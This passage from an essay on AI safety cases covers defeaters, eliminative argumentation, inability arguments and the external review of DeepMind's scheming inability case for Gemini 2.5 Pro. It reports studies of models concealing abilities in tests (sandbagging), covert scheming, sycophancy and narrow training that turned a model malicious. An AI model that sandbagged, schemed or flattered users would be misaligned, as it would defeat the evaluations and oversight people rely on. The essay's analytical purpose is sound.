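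> 0.2(1 − *s*) / [0.8 + 0.2(1 − *s*)].

This is about 10 percent if *s* is 0.58 and 16 percent if *s* is 0.22. The audit helps in both cases, but less than a developer might hope.

These figures need adjustment before they can be applied to real audits. AuditBench's investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a better one might find more. But it was told that there was something to find, and deliberate narrow training can leave traces that make a flaw easier to detect than one that arises by accident. A more fundamental problem is that researchers can only plant flaws they have thought of. The benchmark therefore measures how well an investigator finds flaws that somebody else already knows about, and nobody can measure how well it would find flaws that no one has thought of.

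### How a safety case works

Developers have to decide whether to release a system even though their search for flaws was imperfect. In other dangerous industries, people often support such a decision with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers are supposed to keep a safety case up to date until they retire the system.

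Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to summarise patients' records. Its safety case might contain:

- **A claim:** The system is safe enough for drafting summaries that a doctor will check.
- **An argument:** The system rarely leaves out anything important, and doctors will notice most of the omissions that do occur.
- **Evidence:** Tests on past records, and a trial in which doctors checked summaries with deliberate omissions.
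- **Recorded doubts:** The past records came from adults, and doctors may check less carefully after months of good summaries.

Engineers call the recorded doubts *defeaters*. A defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false, that the evidence is unreliable, or that the conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence. Writing defeaters down helps developers remember them and lets outsiders see what is missing more easily.

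John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of the Software Engineering Institute, made defeaters the centre of a method called *eliminative argumentation*. People list the reasons why a claim might be false and try to remove each one, instead of accumulating evidence in its favour. For example, the claim that a lamp will light when someone presses the switch might be false because the bulb is dead, the power is off or the wiring is broken. Testing the bulb removes one of these three doubts, and confidence grows as people remove the others. Goodenough and his colleagues express this confidence as a fraction, such as two doubts removed out of three. They took the idea from L. Jonathan Cohen, the philosopher who distinguished acceptance from belief.

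The method has real advantages. Ten more tests of the bulb say nothing about the wiring, and the fraction makes that obvious. But it is eliminative inference again, and it is only as good as the list. Suppose four listed doubts have a probability of 0.05 each and the claim is true unless one of them, or something unlisted, is the case. Removing all four gives a perfect score of four out of four. If the probability of an unlisted problem was 0.05, the claim now has a probability of

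> 0.75 / 0.80 ≈ 0.94.

If the catch-all's prior probability was 0.15, the claim's probability is only 0.65 / 0.80, or about 0.81. The score is the same in both cases because the catch-all is not on the list. People can, and probably should, add "there is a problem we haven't thought of" as a fifth doubt, but no test will remove it.

A second team can give some idea of how incomplete the list is. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Similarly, suppose a developer lists 12 serious doubts and an independent team lists 10, of which 6 are on both lists. The developer found 6 of the other team's 10, so it probably found about 60 percent of all the doubts there are. This suggests a total of

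> 12 × 10 / 6 = 20,

of which the two teams together have found 16. With only two doubts in common, the estimated total would be 60, and they would have found 20. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all the doubts are equally easy to find. Teams with the same training will find the same things and conclude that little is left. So a large overlap is weak reassurance, but a small one is a clear warning.

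### An argument from inability

The simplest safety case for an AI system is that it couldn't cause the harm, even if it or its user tried. These *inability arguments* were central to the first safety cases for language models, according to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024). Suppose a developer claims that nobody could use a system to break into a well-defended bank's computer network. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out a standard argument for such claims. The argument relies on a *red team*, a group that looks for ways to cause harm so that the developer can prevent it, and on *proxy tasks*, which are safe substitutes for steps in the real attack.

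| What the argument assumes | What would defeat it |
|---|---|
| The red team has identified strategies for breaking in | A dangerous strategy that is missing from its list |
| A system that fails the proxy tasks could not carry out those strategies | A way of carrying one out without the skill that the tasks measure |
| The system fails the tasks even after training on them | A success |
| That training brings out whatever skill the system has | Skill that stays hidden |
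| The system will still fail throughout the period of use | An update, a new tool or a better way of prompting it |
| The red team is about as good at finding strategies as the users and the system are | A user or a system that is more inventive |

This argument deals very well with one kind of unforeseen failure. If the system can't break into the bank, the developer doesn't have to address separately each thing that might make it try, whether that is a hidden objective, a strange effect of fine-tuning or something nobody has imagined.

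It deals less well with unforeseen *routes* to the harm. The last assumption is an ingenious attempt to avoid needing a complete list of routes, since a strategy that nobody finds does no damage. But it requires comparing a small team working for some weeks with everyone who will use the system, and with the system itself. The assumption becomes less plausible as systems become better than people at inventing strategies.

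Developers may also miss a skill because the model hides it in tests. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors had to identify which of five models were concealing their abilities. They classified one of the five correctly at first, and two after they could also train the models. However, training on a single correct answer to a test question brought out the full ability of every model that had been concealing it. A developer may therefore be able to measure a skill without finding out whether the model was hiding it. But the researchers had built the concealment in, and training might work less well on a model that hid its skill for reasons of its own.

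The number of attempts matters as well. Three hundred failed attempts in a row would be good evidence that a system succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, but not that it never succeeds. If its success rate is 0.1 percent, an attacker who can try 3,000 times has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Shah and colleagues also argue that if a system is too weak at hacking to help a skilled person do serious harm, it probably couldn't do such harm on its own either, so the same tests can support both conclusions. In 2025 they warned that such arguments from inability might soon stop applying. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had made the same prediction, because a developer can't argue that a system lacks a dangerous ability once the system has it. The developer must then argue that the system won't use the ability harmfully, and this claim about its behavior is much harder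 to test.

### DeepMind's case and its reviewers

Google DeepMind published an inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. It concerned *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. The argument had two steps:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need to be as stealthy as the best humans and to have a basic understanding of its own situation.
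2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, as its results on a set of tests showed.

A team of six outsiders spent about a day a week for three months examining the safety case. Their report, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), praises DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument but finds fault with both of the argument's steps.

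They challenged the first step by looking for cases in which someone had caused severe harm without stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases one bad change got past the ordinary controls.

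The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike examples are less decisive than the reviewers suggest. Both were accidents, whereas DeepMind's text was mainly about scheming, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own threshold of a billion dollars for severe harm. But CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the claim that people under normal supervision cannot cause severe harm, which DeepMind used partly to support its first step.

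On the second step, the reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model could not do those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. DeepMind had tested the model by itself. In use, a model would also have a memory, tools and software that breaks a job into steps, and these might supply some of the knowledge or stealth it lacked. DeepMind's tests covered one of the eleven components in the reviewers' own sketch of such a system.

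DeepMind had itself listed several defeaters but said that its case would still hold for the near future. The reviewers objected that the company had not estimated the remaining risks or explained why they were acceptable. They could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the case when it released the model or had published it only as research. If it was only research, the case should be judged less harshly, because an exploratory argument with gaps is still useful.

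The reviewers also tried to avoid overlooking things. Each member read the case and wrote down doubts before hearing anyone else's, and the team set out to show that the system was unsafe. These habits make it more likely that a second list will differ from the first. But the reviewers acknowledge that their four months of combined work would be hard to fit into the schedule of a company rushing to release its next model.

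### What a decision to deploy accepts

A developer who releases a system need not believe that it is safe everywhere. The developer can accept a narrower hypothesis, that the system is safe enough for a stated use, within stated limits, for as long as certain things remain true. The hospital, for example, might adopt these terms:

| Part of the decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Stated use | Drafting summaries of adult patients' records |
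| Limits | A doctor reads every summary, and the system cannot change the records |
| Monitoring | Staff compare a random sample of summaries with the full records each week |
| Grounds for withdrawal | Any omission that harms a patient, or an error rate above 1 percent |
| Grounds for a new assessment | An update to the model, a new tool or use in another department |

This fits the reviewers' view that, for the period after release, a safety case should specify when it stops being valid, how people will collect reports of problems, and which changes require a new assessment. DeepMind's case covered "immediate successors" of the model for four months, but did not tie that period to anything measurable. This worried the reviewers because developers deliberately improve abilities during such periods, including some, such as planning, that could undermine the case.

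Companies' own rules have some of these features. The September 2025 version of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines *critical capability levels*, at which a model could do severe harm without further precautions. The company releases a model to the public only after judging the model's results against those levels acceptable. It also sets lower alert thresholds, and if one model stays below them, it assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will not reach the critical levels. This rule is clear, but it covers only listed dangers. The reviewers point out that the framework leaves out plain mistakes and combinations of its categories, such as a malicious user working with a misaligned model.

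After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy, treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. The new tests should prevent another sycophantic update, but they will do little to catch other failures that nobody has foreseen. The other two changes are more promising because neither requires anyone to know in advance what will go wrong.

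Anthropic openly accepts some doubt in its August risk report. It claims only that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low, which is the kind of claim a decision to deploy needs.

Governments have been more specific about which losses are too great. New York's RAISE Act, as the reviewers summarise it, counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or severely injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. Britain's National Protective Security Authority counts harm as severe at 101 to 1,000 deaths, or at losses of billions of pounds. Shah and colleagues don't specify a threshold because they think society should set it. They have a point, but a developer can't say how much evidence is enough without some figure. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closest to the hospital's terms. Signatories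 that develop the most capable models agree to monitor those models after release, report serious incidents, and restrict or withdraw a model if its risks become unacceptable.

All of this depends on someone understanding the terms. Companies now produce safety documents quickly with AI's help, so a safety case may look coherent even though nobody has thought it through. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the decision-maker write a statement of what they understand, with a register of what they don't. It also treats unease as a reason to look for further defeaters, which is what OpenAI's testers needed someone to do. Its tests of understanding have not yet been tried on real decision-makers.

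### When nobody can undo the harm

The case for conditional deployment is strong when mistakes are small or reversible. No finite set of tests would have covered everything that hundreds of millions of people do with ChatGPT, and a few days of real use revealed what weeks of testing had missed. Shah and colleagues recommend this approach, which they call "observe and mitigate", for many risks. Developers release a technology in stages, watch for trouble, and add precautions against the problems that occur. Holding every system back until nobody could think of another objection would do less good.

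Even the GPT-4o case was only partly reversible, because OpenAI could restore the old model but could not undo whatever people had done on the new one's advice. A smaller first release might not have helped either, since the A/B test was already a small first release. OpenAI measured whether people liked the model, and they did. A trial protects people only if the developer measures something that would turn out differently if the system were harmful.

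Even a large trial can miss rare failures. That is tolerable if each failure wastes an hour of someone's work, but if a single one could kill thousands of people, the developer has to decide what to do before one occurs.

Shah and colleagues accept this, and say that "observe and mitigate" is not enough for harm on such a scale. They note that the Manhattan Project scientists had to rule out a runaway reaction by theoretical analysis. Those scientists could calculate from well-tested physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of what a language model will do in situations unlike those it was tested in.

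A plan for withdrawal may also fail when people need it. Barrett and colleagues imagine a company that uses an AI system to write software for robots that work alongside people. The company may notice a problem too late to respond, or the system may become more capable before the next assessment. Withdrawing the system also would not remove the code it wrote from robots that customers already own. If a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw the model, because anyone may have a copy.

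DeepMind's answer relies partly on the assumption that abilities grow without large jumps, so that weaker systems will reveal most problems before stronger ones can make them catastrophic. This is a reasonable assumption about abilities, and it is the best argument for continuing to release systems in stages. It is less reassuring about behaviour, because in Betley's experiment a small amount of narrow training turned a well-behaved model malicious without making it more capable.

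Behavioural tests alone cannot justify deploying a system that might cause a disaster. Evaluators would need about three million representative trials without a failure to support the claim "fewer than one disaster in a million uses" as well as 300 trials supported "under 1 percent", and they would have to start again whenever the developer changed the system. The reviewers of DeepMind's case also conclude, from experience in other industries, that such tests are not enough.

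A developer in that position needs an argument that covers failures nobody has listed. An inability argument can do this as long as it is true. A limit on use can also do this if it keeps the worst possible loss small. For example, a system might draft changes to a power grid's settings but have no means of making them. If neither is available, the developer should not deploy the system for that use, even with monitoring and a promise to withdraw it.
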